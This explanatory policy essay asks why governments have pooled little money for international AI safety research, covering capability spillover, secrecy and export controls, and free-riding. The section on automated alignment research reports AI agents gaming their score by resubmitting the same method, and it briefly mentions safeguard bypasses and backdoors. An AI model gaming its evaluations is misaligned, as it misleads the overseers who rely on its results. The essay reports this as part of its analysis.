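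The scoring method could matter as much as the subject being studied. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a weather model is well calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days when it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a score that isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20.

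The main difficulty for the argument about leaks is the direction of cause. Ren and colleagues compared finished models, and their results suggest that more capable models do better on many safety tests, which is different from safety research making models more capable. A defence ministry worried about spillover needs evidence that safety research has this effect, and the InstructGPT experiment is better evidence of it than any of these correlations.

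*Safetywashing* does raise another problem for a shared fund. The title refers to presenting progress in capability as progress in safety, and Ren and colleagues identify winning grants as one motive. A team could ask for money to make models "more truthful", raise their scores by making them more capable in general, and publish the method. The fund would then have paid for capability research. Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability, which would make this easier to spot.

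Later research has confirmed some of these findings but made it harder to speak of one general relationship. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Developers often report one score from the BBQ bias test as their only measure of bias, but that score tracked reasoning ability more closely than other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had warned about a version of the same test. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently, so "safety" may cover several largely unrelated things.

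The results also vary with the kind of behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' inclination to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. But *LPS-Bench* (2026) found that more capable models were generally safer when operating a computer through long tasks, though capability alone did not make them reliable. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how models apply human rights to people's lives, the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on safety.

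A study of robot planning shows how a positive correlation between capability and safety can mislead. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) found that, across 18 open models, safety improved with size at a little under half the rate of planning ability. The larger models seemed safer mainly because more of their plans could work. Suppose half of the workable plans are safe for both a small model and a larger one. If 40% of the small model's plans work, 20% are both workable and safe. If 80% of the larger model's plans work, that figure doubles to 40%, even though its workable plans are no more likely to be safe.

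Small samples are another reason for caution. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recognise harmless behaviour by AI agents. Their scores had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on a general knowledge test when nine models were included, but 0.16 when 20 were. Ren and colleagues studied only 26 chat models, all from 2024 or earlier, so their exact figures may not hold for current systems.

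### When AI agents do the safety research

The agents that raised the benchmark scores without seeing the questions were doing alignment research. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work with Anthropic, built them from the company's model Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model for about half an hour. It then received a score, shared the result with the other agents and repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

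The best methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had not been told about, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

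The study is some evidence against close entanglement between safety and capability. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, and the agents still found ways to make the models safer. But the check did not exclude methods that improved those abilities. A method that made a model both more honest and better at mathematics would have passed, so the study cannot rule out spillover from safety research into capability.

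The tools are harder to separate from capability research than the methods they produced. An agent that proposes a change, trains a model, checks the score and tries again could do the same with a coding test. The researchers published their code, so another team could replace the safety benchmarks with capability tests. The researchers warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to obtain. If so, the same tools could speed up capability research more than safety research. But a well-resourced rival could build such a system itself, so publishing this one may not help it much.

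Automation also makes safety research depend on capable AI. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, using only about 2,400 training examples. The improved model scored 65% on a test of aligned behaviour, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. If this kind of research becomes normal, a shared fund would need access to very capable models, and the developers' home governments might not want to grant it.

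All this applies to problems that someone can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research also includes important tasks where people struggle to judge whether the work is right. AI agents could make mistakes on these tasks that nobody notices, leaving developers wrongly confident that a system is safe. Even on the measurable tasks, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

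### Four risks in four areas

Spillover is only part of what a government might fear from joint research. Bucknall and colleagues sort the dangers mentioned in the first section into four risks: advancing the global frontier of AI capability, helping a rival to catch up, exposing sensitive information (such as the weak points of a power grid) and giving a hostile partner an opening to do harm. They assessed these risks in four areas of research:

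| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances a rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems or data centres | Unlikely for most checks | Possible if a check reveals unknown features of a model | Possible through hardware details or inspections | A hidden backdoor could fake compliance |
| Protocols: shared rules and best practices | Very unlikely | Minimal | Little, if the rules avoid sensitive topics | No direct opening, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
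| Infrastructure: shared software and computing power | Possible, though the extra effect may be small | Possible, though partners could notice more easily | Depends on how far it builds on national systems | Partners could misuse computing power or plant backdoors |
| Evaluations: tests of abilities and safety | Unlikely directly | Possible through techniques that draw out a model's full abilities | Serious for cyberattacks and weapons, small for bias | Limited for shared questions, greater for joint tests of models |

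They think it is easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols consist mostly of what everyone already knows, so there is little to leak. Verification is less simple, because an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also see how its owner protects them. But the partners can agree in advance on what to check and develop the tools in public so that outsiders can look for backdoors.

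Bucknall and colleagues don't say that governments should avoid the two harder areas. A test for false or biased answers, for example, reveals few national secrets.

Their assessment rests on judgement and examples, and they did not set out to measure the benefits of cooperation. Their work would help the defence ministry of the invented government in the first section estimate the damage from a fund, but not the value of the research. That matters because research that is safe to share may also be worth less. For example, a protocol that codifies common knowledge gives a rival nothing new, but it may not make anyone much safer.

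The four areas also leave out alignment training such as RLHF and most interpretability research, which provide the clearest examples of safety work that makes AI more capable. A government could accept every judgement in the table and still object to a fund for alignment research.

### Seatbelts and brakes

Safety research could also encourage riskier uses of AI, even if it had no effect on what AI systems can do. RAND compares safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes", which could help Chinese organisations to "drive faster and more dangerously". If AI becomes more reliable, armed forces may use it where they would not have dared to before. American officials once had a similar fear about giving Pakistan permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear launches.

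Suppose a navy runs ten autonomous patrol boats, each with a 2% chance of causing a serious incident in a year. It can expect one incident every five years. Shared research then cuts the risk for each boat to 0.5%. With ten boats, the navy would expect one incident every 20 years. But if it decides to run 60 boats because they are safer, it can expect one roughly every three years. The research reduces the total number of incidents only if the navy keeps its fleet below 40 boats.

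RAND does not estimate how strongly militaries would react in this way, and the reaction probably varies by use. The argument also applies to any safety measure that works, and RAND accepts that even cooperation on non-technical topics could have the effect. Taken far enough, the argument would mean preferring that a rival's AI stay dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with the view that harm from AI accidents crosses borders.

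One reply to these worries is that rivals will find most of the results anyway. China has highly skilled AI researchers, and withholding a discovery may only delay them. RAND partly agrees but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if progress speeds up. It therefore suggests limiting talks with China to non-technical subjects such as risk management and accident reporting.

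The risk that safety research will also help a rival build more capable AI is mainly an argument against publishing. It counts against a pooled international fund only to the extent that the fund would publish work that governments would otherwise keep secret or not do at all. If a government would otherwise pay for the same work at home and publish it, pooling the money gives a rival little extra. OpenAI published its InstructGPT results without any international fund, and Chinese developers could read them. American and Chinese scientists also already work together. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety.

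### Which research does the worry cover?

The evidence that safety research also makes AI more capable is strongest for training that makes models follow their users' wishes. The claim is plausible for tests of dangerous skills, because a rival could reuse the scorer or the techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. For interpretability, the evidence is a few cases in which the findings seem to have helped make models more capable, though nobody has shown by how much.

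The link between safety research and greater capability is weak for shared protocols and for checks on how much computing power a developer has used. Guest and Williams add three technical subjects where they expect little spillover. One is the safety of AI systems that interact with each other. Even simple programs can cause trouble when they interact, as in the sudden stock-market crash of 2010. The others are methods that keep a system from seeking too much influence, and anomaly detection, which looks for signs that a system is behaving dangerously. They still think many insights about technical safety would help a rival at least somewhat.

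Nobody seems to have tested these expert judgements on a large scale. *Safetywashing* left out anomaly detection, for example, because the field had no well-established benchmarks. A proper test would apply a safety method to a model and measure what else the model then does better, as the InstructGPT team did for RLHF.

The second premise of the demand-side explanation, that shared safety research would give a rival something useful, therefore holds for only part of what a fund might buy. If a government refused to pay for shared alignment training but joined a fund for anomaly detection, spillover would be a good explanation. If it refused both, it would need another reason, such as fear of bolder deployment or hope that somebody else would pay.

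## How does secrecy get in the way of a shared research fund?

Secrecy rules can keep a government out of a shared fund even if it wants the research and is willing to pay. A fund works by letting people in many countries see the same proposals, models and results, but government and company rules prevent much of this sharing.

Four sets of rules matter most. Classification restricts a document to people whom a government has vetted and who need it for their work. Export controls require a licence to pass certain technology to a foreigner. Intelligence-sharing rules let the country that supplied a secret decide who else may see it. Company confidentiality usually rests on a contract in which testers promise to get the developer's permission before revealing what they learn about an unreleased model.

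The information behind these rules falls into four groups:

| What is secret | Who usually guards it | Safety research that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related test content, such as questions about bomb design and the correct answers | Defence, energy and intelligence agencies | Tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon |
| Weaknesses in defences, such as an unrepaired flaw in a power company's software or a way around a model's filters | Security agencies, AI developers and the owners of the systems | Cyber evaluations and tests of safeguards |
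| Training methods and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | AI developers | Interpretability and alignment research on the most advanced models |
| Results about named models | The developer and whoever ran the test | Comparisons between models and investigations of accidents |

To see how the rules would affect a grant, suppose ten governments each pay €50 million a year into a shared fund. A team in Nairobi asks the fund for €2 million to find out whether new AI models can break into the software that runs water pumps.

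### Choosing projects and reviewers

Before anyone can apply for money, the ten governments have to agree on a research agenda. Suppose British intelligence has learned that criminals used an AI model to attack a waterworks. The British delegate wants €40 million for research on water systems but can't tell the other nine governments why, because sharing the evidence would reveal how Britain got it. They may refuse, or suspect the delegate of trying to favour British firms.

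The American executive order of June 2026 would cause a similar problem, because it uses a classified benchmark to determine which models need review. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, contrasts this with the European Union, where published law sets out when the EU's AI Office may question developers and test their models. A fund's board could plan research around the European rules, but not around the American threshold unless the US government showed it to every member.

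A detailed call for proposals can also reveal what worries the people who wrote it. They can reveal less by keeping the call vague, but then applicants, such as a team in Nairobi, have to guess what research the fund wants.

Other experts then have to judge the proposal. Reviewers of the water project would want to see the flaws that the team plans to use, some of which may still exist in pumps around the world. Tests about nuclear weapons are even harder to review, because under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of these weapons is generally secret from the moment it exists, even if its author has never worked for the government. A physicist who corrects a wrong answer in such a test could create a new secret. The reviewers would therefore need security clearances, which the United States rarely gives to foreigners.

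The United States designed some of its own testing around these limits. On 20 November 2024, its AI Safety Institute announced a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). All the members came from the American government, including the Pentagon, the NSA, and the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories. This let the civilian institute work with people who already held clearances and knew the secrets. On the same day, the institute opened the first meeting of the international network in San Francisco. It was willing to test AI with other countries, but it kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks within TRAINS.

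The products of secret work can sometimes be shared more widely than the work itself. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency helped Anthropic build a filter that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic announced it in August 2025 and said it would share the approach with other developers. A company can use such a filter without knowing everything that the agency's experts know about bombs. The team in Nairobi could not have helped build the filter, but might still benefit from it.

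### Getting access to the models

Suppose the Nairobi team wins its grant anyway. It now needs the models, and many of the strongest belong to American companies.

Developers and testers have no agreed standard for how much access is enough. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, as RUSI notes, and developers hesitate to give the AI Office access because it also regulates them. A research fund could not fine companies, so they might find it less threatening. But RUSI's research found that outside testers need deeper access as models become more sophisticated, so companies would have to trust the fund with increasing access.

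Under export controls, a researcher's nationality can also matter. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". Sharing the technology with a Kenyan researcher in California might then require the same licence as sending it to her colleagues in Nairobi.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cyber defenders. On 12 June the department told Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic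 could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The department's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic says that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Its notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, specifically mentioned deemed exports.

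Foreign researchers lost access, although for most of that time Americans lost it too. The US government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June, while foreign partners had to wait. The European Union had negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it Mythos in early June, then lost access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). SC Media UK reported that Legion, a legal start-up, sued because its developers in Canada could no longer use the models.

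The effect on foreign safety institutes is harder to establish. The directive's wording covered their staff, and Chatham House says the American restrictions reached institutes outside the United States. But Britain's institute had already tested both models for risks before their release, a minister told peers in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The directive came too late to stop those tests, though it would have blocked any follow-up work that needed the models. Britain sought an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, but the British government reportedly denied asking.

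Britain had more trouble getting access in September, this time without a formal ban. Before releasing its next model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave it to comparable American organisations but not to the British institute, according to a Financial Times report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 that month but did not get the newer version either. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision.

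Later in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Politico article cited by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. An unnamed official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier that month, so the policy may have been newer or looser than the official claimed.

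By 12 October the British had regained access to the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that access would continue, but told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The access depends on voluntary agreements with developers, according to the Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

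Britain lost and regained access within a few weeks, but a research grant might run for three years. The Nairobi team would also have much less influence than the British government. A University of Surrey paper on the June events advises governments to negotiate guaranteed access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Ten governments might get better terms together than Britain did alone, but they might also alarm Washington. The Next Web, discussing the views of Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, suggests that a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

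### Checking the work and publishing it

The fund's auditors would want proof that the team had spent its €2 million on the promised work. The best proof would be the team's test records, but its contract with the developer might forbid sharing them. The auditors could ask the developer to confirm that the tests took place, but they would then be relying on a company with an interest in the results.

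If the research succeeds, the team will have a list of ways to break into water pumps. Researchers often tell the manufacturer about such flaws first and publish after it has repaired them. The June order provided for an American clearinghouse to handle software weaknesses, apparently the one known as Gold Eagle. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes it as a task for national-security agencies. Anthropic has promised to take part and to give the US government its threat reports before publishing them, but its promise doesn't give other governments the same early warning. A fund would need a rule for who hears about a flaw first, and each member would probably want to be included.

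Unclassified research can also go unpublished. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government put the new order into effect. The article, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed sources, who said that CAISI was still testing models internally. In its reply to the Journal, the White House praised Cairncross and said that the whole administration was working closely together, but did not address the instruction.

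CAISI's main task was unclassified testing, so the rules on classified information don't fully explain the halt. The Journal presents the halt as a sign of growing concern about national security, but some officials also saw a struggle for control, with Cairncross and his allies wanting more say over testing. The two motives may be impossible to separate, since officials who want control can usually say that security requires it.

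OpenAI defended CAISI. It discussed the importance of preserving the centre's power with officials and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI reportedly objected mainly to weakening CAISI. Companies may worry that security officials will be slower than CAISI to approve their models, which would give them a commercial reason to defend the centre whether or not it publishes anything.

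On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked for the reports themselves in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The commerce secretary had invited both to help run the centre, according to CNA. In the letter, published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd argues that open findings help other researchers. He also argues that publication helps security, because CAISI had exposed weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them.

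There is no sign that the centre has resumed publishing its research. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and in November the Associated Press still described publication as having stopped. One of CAISI's conclusions became public on 30 June, when Anthropic announced that the centre's researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That account came from the company whose safeguards were tested, without a CAISI report that anyone could check.

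A government that can stop its own institute from publishing might want the same power over a shared fund, at least for results about its own companies' models. American export rules generally exempt the results of basic research if the researchers are free to publish them. A clause letting a defence ministry block publication, meant to reassure one member, could remove that exemption and make it illegal to send the results to another member without a licence. The exemption also doesn't cover controlled technology that researchers need for their work, so it wouldn't have helped anyone who needed Fable 5 in June.

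### Why governments prefer to share secrets in pairs

Even unpublished results would have to reach all ten members, but they would be subject to originator control. Under this rule, whoever receives a secret must ask the government that supplied it before passing it on. If Britain tells Canada about a flaw in water pumps, Canada can't tell Japan without Britain's permission. The rule protects Britain's source, and Britain can keep sharing because it knows where its secrets will go.

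Originator control works well between two countries. If Britain shares a secret with Canada, it knows who will see it, can judge how well Canada protects it and can expect something in return. In a shared fund with ten members, Britain has to trust all nine others. Suppose each has a 2% chance of leaking the secret each year, independently of the others. The annual risk of a leak is 2% if Britain tells only Canada, but about 17% if it tells all nine. Britain could find that too high even if it considers none of them a rival.

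Researchers also need more permissions when they combine information from several countries. A safety filter that draws on secrets from Britain, France, Japan and the United States might need the consent of all four before a fifth country could use it. Any of the four could refuse without explanation, because the reason might also be secret.

Small groups can solve some of these problems. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have exchanged intelligence for decades through the Five Eyes alliance, helped by common procedures. They could probably pay for secret AI evaluations together, but the group would exclude Germany, Japan and the team in Nairobi.

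The invented fund could end up with two classes of member. All ten governments would pay €50 million, but perhaps only four could use the most sensitive results. The other six would have little reason to keep paying for those results, and they could not free-ride on them either, because they would never see them.

It is hard to say how much originator control has mattered for AI. Chatham House observes that the Trump administration prefers bilateral partnerships to decisions among many countries. But that preference is general and also covers data centre deals, which involve few intelligence secrets, so the administration might avoid a common fund even if every result were public.

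### Research that needs no secrets

A lot of safety research involves no secrets, and this is the best argument against secrecy as an explanation for the missing money. Suppose the Nairobi team drops the water pumps and proposes to train an AI model not to flatter its users. The fund can build its agenda from published papers and invite anyone to apply, and reviewers need no security clearances. The team can download a model whose weights are already public, and nobody in Washington can switch off the copy on its computers. The team can publish its method and code, and all ten governments can use them.

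Several of the studies behind the evidence on spillover used open models, including Chen and colleagues' work on small ones. Much research on interpretability, anomaly detection, bias and how AI systems interact could also use open models and invented or public data. Work on the mathematics behind alignment methods doesn't require access to a model.

These examples show that open safety research is possible and sometimes valuable, but they do not show what share of the field is open. Open models are also imperfect substitutes for closed ones. RUSI reports that some are catching up with the strongest systems on cyber tests, but that closed models are still better at the most difficult kinds of hacking. Other behaviours may appear first in the most capable models. The experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 depended on a model that only Anthropic could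 provide.

Research can also become sensitive halfway through. For example, a team studying flattery in AI models might discover a sentence that bypasses the safeguards of every major model. The team could tell the developers, withhold the sentence and publish the rest. The fund would need a procedure for these rare cases, but they wouldn't require it to get security clearance for every reviewer in advance.

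Secrecy is a good explanation for why governments have no common fund for nuclear or advanced cyber evaluations, but a poor one for why they have none for basic alignment research. If secrecy were the main obstacle, governments could run the secret evaluations separately and pool money for the rest. Britain and Canada do support alignment research jointly through the Alignment Project, but the programme is much smaller than one would expect if secrecy were the only obstacle.

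A defender of the secrecy explanation can answer that security officials decide which work is too sensitive to share, and may change their minds. CAISI's unclassified reports were acceptable in the spring of 2026 but not in June. Fable 5 was placed under export control three days after its public release. A finance ministry might reasonably hesitate to put €50 million a year into open research if its allies could later restrict the results or the models needed to get them. This makes secrecy a somewhat broader deterrent than the list of actual secrets would suggest. But the deterrent works through uncertainty, which a government that valued the research could limit by starting with open models and a small budget.

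### Spending that outsiders cannot see

Secrecy also makes it harder to tell what governments want, because public budgets omit most details of classified spending. The United States publishes annual totals for national and military intelligence but discloses almost nothing about how the money is spent. Britain publishes a combined figure for its three main intelligence agencies. Either country could be spending large sums on AI evaluations that outsiders couldn't find in its public budget.

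Secrecy makes comparisons between institutes' budgets misleading. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. But that excludes the cost of the NSA's classified benchmark and the Energy Department's nuclear-related AI tests, so the ratio doesn't show how much each country spends on testing AI. If those costs came to $90 million a year (an invented figure), the American total would be ten times the centre's budget.

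Intelligence allies could even be sharing the cost of such work in secret. This would not count as a pooled fund, because the Nairobi team could not apply, but it would mean that governments had found a way to jointly pay for the research they considered most urgent. Small public budgets are therefore weak evidence that governments place little value on weapons and cyber tests. They are better evidence that governments place little value on basic alignment research, since most of it can be done openly and governments have less reason to hide what they spend on it.

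## Could free-riding explain the missing money on its own?

Most basic alignment research can be done without secrets, yet governments have pooled very little money for it. This may be partly because the research is open. If Canada can read every result without paying, it has less reason to pay.

The American economist Paul Samuelson gave the theory of public goods its modern form in 1954, though the idea goes back to writers such as John Stuart Mill, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. Samuelson worked out that a society should keep buying a public good until the combined benefit to everyone from one more unit equals the cost of that unit.

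He also saw that this is hard to do in practice, because people who expect to pay according to how much they want something have a reason to pretend they don't want it. Governments do too. A government that hopes to keep its contribution low may play down its interest in a fund, and so sound a lot like one that fears leaks.

### Why large allies pay more

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) applied the theory to countries to explain why the United States paid so much of NATO's costs when its European allies were much closer to the Soviet army.

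They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, facing the same enemy. To put numbers on it, suppose Big would buy ten units of defence if it were alone, and Little would buy four. Once they are allies, each unit protects both. If Little goes on buying four, Big needs only six more to reach ten. But ten units is far more than Little was willing to pay for, so Little stops buying and Big pays for all ten.

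Ten units is also too few, because Big stops when another unit is no longer worth the cost to Big, and ignores what that unit would be worth to Little. In practice the result is less extreme, because free protection saves Little money, and Little may spend some of the savings on defence. But Big can't easily use threats to get a better deal, because it would lose more than Little if the alliance's forces shrank.

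The NATO figures for 1964 fit the free-riding explanation fairly well. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, and Luxembourg, the smallest of the 14 members in the data, spent 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of an economy and the percentage it spent was 0.49, which was statistically significant. By these figures, the United States accounted for about 60% of the members' combined output and about 71% of their defence spending.

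Payments for shared facilities, such as pipelines and supply depots, followed the opposite pattern. The allies had negotiated fixed percentages, so each paid a set share of any addition. In 1960 the United States had about 63% of the members' national income but paid only 37% of these costs. Relative to its income, Norway paid about seven times as much as the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser attribute this mainly to the fixed percentages, which let a country get a whole pipeline for a small part of its price. But the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually belonged to the countries that hosted them, so local benefits probably contributed too.

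Local benefits also explain why Portugal, with the second-smallest economy in the data, spent 7.7% of its output on defence, a higher percentage than any ally except the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and the same soldiers counted towards NATO's strength. The economist Todd Sandler later developed this idea into a "joint-product" model, in which one purchase gives the buyer a private benefit and its allies a public one. The larger the private benefit, the less a country gains by waiting for others to spend. In 1980 Sandler and John Forbes found that the link between the size of an ally's economy and the share of it spent on defence had weakened after NATO began to rely more on conventional forces, which are more useful to the country that owns them.

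National AI safety institutes look like joint products, meaning that they produce a public good and also benefit the government that funds them. That government gets trained staff, better access to developers and advice it can trust, while other countries get whatever the institute publishes. Similarly, Canada's grant to LawZero brings computing infrastructure to Canada. Governments that free-ride may therefore spend quite a lot on safety at home and still put nothing into an international fund that offers them only the public good.

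### Five countries and one unit of research

Free-riding can leave safety research unfunded even when it is worth doing. Suppose one unit of research costs 1 and each of five countries gains 0.3 from it. Together they gain 1.5, which is more than the cost. But a country that paid for it alone would spend 1 to gain 0.3, so none of them does.

Course slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) on a model by the economist Scott Barrett give the condition for this trap as *bN* > 1 > *b* > 0, where *b* is one country's gain for each unit of cost and *N* is the number of countries. The research has to be worth the cost to the group but not to any single member. If the same total gain of 1.5 were divided unequally, with 1.1 going to one country and 0.1 to each of the others, the first country would pay on its own. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting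 Issues* (2006), Barrett notes that differences between countries make public goods easier to supply.

A binding deal to split the cost solves the problem for five equal countries. Each pays 0.2 and gains 0.3, so each is 0.1 better off. But as Barrett explains, there is no world government to enforce such a deal, so the members must want to keep it.

If one of the five countries leaves, it gains 0.3 without paying. The other four pay 0.25 each, which leaves them 0.05 better off, so they keep the fund going. If a second country left, the remaining three would have to pay 0.33 each for a gain of 0.3, and they would close the fund. Each of the four therefore has a good reason to stay.

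Even if countries are completely selfish, this model predicts a fund of four with one free-rider, rather than no fund. The ten governments in the first section are in a similar position. Any five of them could pay €100 million each and gain €120 million each, whatever the other five do. An argument about who gets to stay out could still stop them, since each would rather free-ride. That argument might easily last three years, but it would be easier to overcome than a situation in which nobody will pay unless everybody does.

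Now suppose the research also helps rivals, and each country counts this as a loss:

| Loss to each country from spillover | Net gain to each | Net gain to all five | Result for each if all five share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.10 better off |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.05 better off |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | No change |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.05 worse off |

With a loss of 0.15, the research is worth less to the group than it costs, so the countries would be right to turn it down however they shared the cost.

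With a loss of 0.05, the five could still gain from a deal, so security worries alone would not stop them. But if one country leaves, the other four gain exactly 1 between them and pay exactly 1, so they have no reason to continue, and even the smallest administrative cost would end the fund. Without this mild security worry, the fund could survive one free-rider. The two barriers together can therefore leave the fund empty when neither would do so alone.

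Finally, suppose that only the leading country worries about rivals, and loses 0.4 because it has the most to protect. It is 0.1 worse off on balance and stays out. The other four still gain 1.2 between them, enough to pay for the research themselves. None of them can safely free-ride, because the remaining three would gain only 0.9 between them, which is too little to pay for it.

But the leader can't escape its loss by staying out, because the four will publish their results, so it has a reason to discourage them. If it restricted access to its models and reduced the gain for each of the others from 0.3 to 0.24, together they would gain only 0.96 and the fund would fail. The events around Fable 5 in June 2026 suggest that such a restriction is possible, though the American government was not trying to stop a research fund.

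### Is one good laboratory enough?

The example assumes that contributions add up, but they don't always. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares this assumption with two others. Suppose three countries put in 2, 5 and 9 units of effort. If the efforts add up, the world gets 16. If only the lowest counts, as when a flood comes over the lowest part of a sea wall, the world gets 2, and economists call the good weakest-link. If only the highest counts, as in a race to find a cure, the world gets 9, and the good is called best-shot.

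Free-riding is milder with a weakest-link good, since nobody else can make up for a country that does too little, and worse with a best-shot good, where any effort below the best is wasted. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found strong support for this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. They also note that people generally free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. That is a reason to be cautious about blaming free-riding for all of the missing money, although a finance ministry may be less generous than a volunteer in an experiment.

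Barrett applied similar categories to countries. Anomaly's (2009) review of Barrett's 2007 book, *Why Cooperate?*, gives the example of a missile system for diverting an asteroid, which one country could supply for everyone. Eradicating polio requires every country to take part. Slowing climate change is in between, because it requires most large countries but could succeed without a small one such as Monaco.

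A discovery in AI safety looks like a best-shot good, meaning that everyone's benefit depends on the single most successful effort. If a laboratory in London finds a reliable way to tell when a model is lying and publishes it, nobody needs to find it again. Countries are therefore strongly tempted to wait for someone else to make the discovery. But the world may not need a pooled fund, because one rich country could pay its best laboratory and give the answer away.

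This argument has two limits. First, nobody knows beforehand which laboratory will succeed, so several attempts are worth more than one. If each has an independent 20% chance of success, five attempts have a 67% chance of producing at least one success. Second, the country that pays will choose the problems it cares about. Barrett makes this point about vaccines, which scientists developed for global diseases but not for diseases that threaten only the poorest countries. Similarly, Britain might pay for a lie detector that works in English and leave a team in Nairobi to develop one that works in Swahili.

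Using the discovery is closer to a weakest-link problem. If four developers use the lie detector and a fifth doesn't, the fifth could still release a deceptive system that causes harm everywhere. It isn't a pure case, because a careless developer can do less damage with a weak model than with a strong one. Cornes (2007) calls goods like this "weaker link" goods, where the lowest contribution matters most but the others also count.

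The careless developer may not lack research money. It might have read the paper and decided that the method would slow its next release. A research fund would do little to change that decision, but rules or help with installing the method might.

The weakest-link problem also weakens the security argument. Suppose the careless developer is in China. An American government that wants to keep harm from crossing its border has a reason to give that developer the method for free, but if it also cares about relative gains, it has a reason to withhold the same method. Which reason is stronger depends on how likely an accident is and how much the method helps with anything besides safety.

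### What each explanation predicts

The burden-sharing and demand-side explanations lead to different expectations about how governments will behave. In the table, "middle powers" are states that have real resources and influence but do not lead in AI as the United States and China do.

| | If free-riding is the barrier | If security worry is the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| National spending | Low on open research, and lower still when other countries spend more | Possibly high, with the results kept at home, and higher when a rival spends more |
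| Who pays most | The country with the most to gain, probably the United States | Middle powers, while the leader pays little or nothing |
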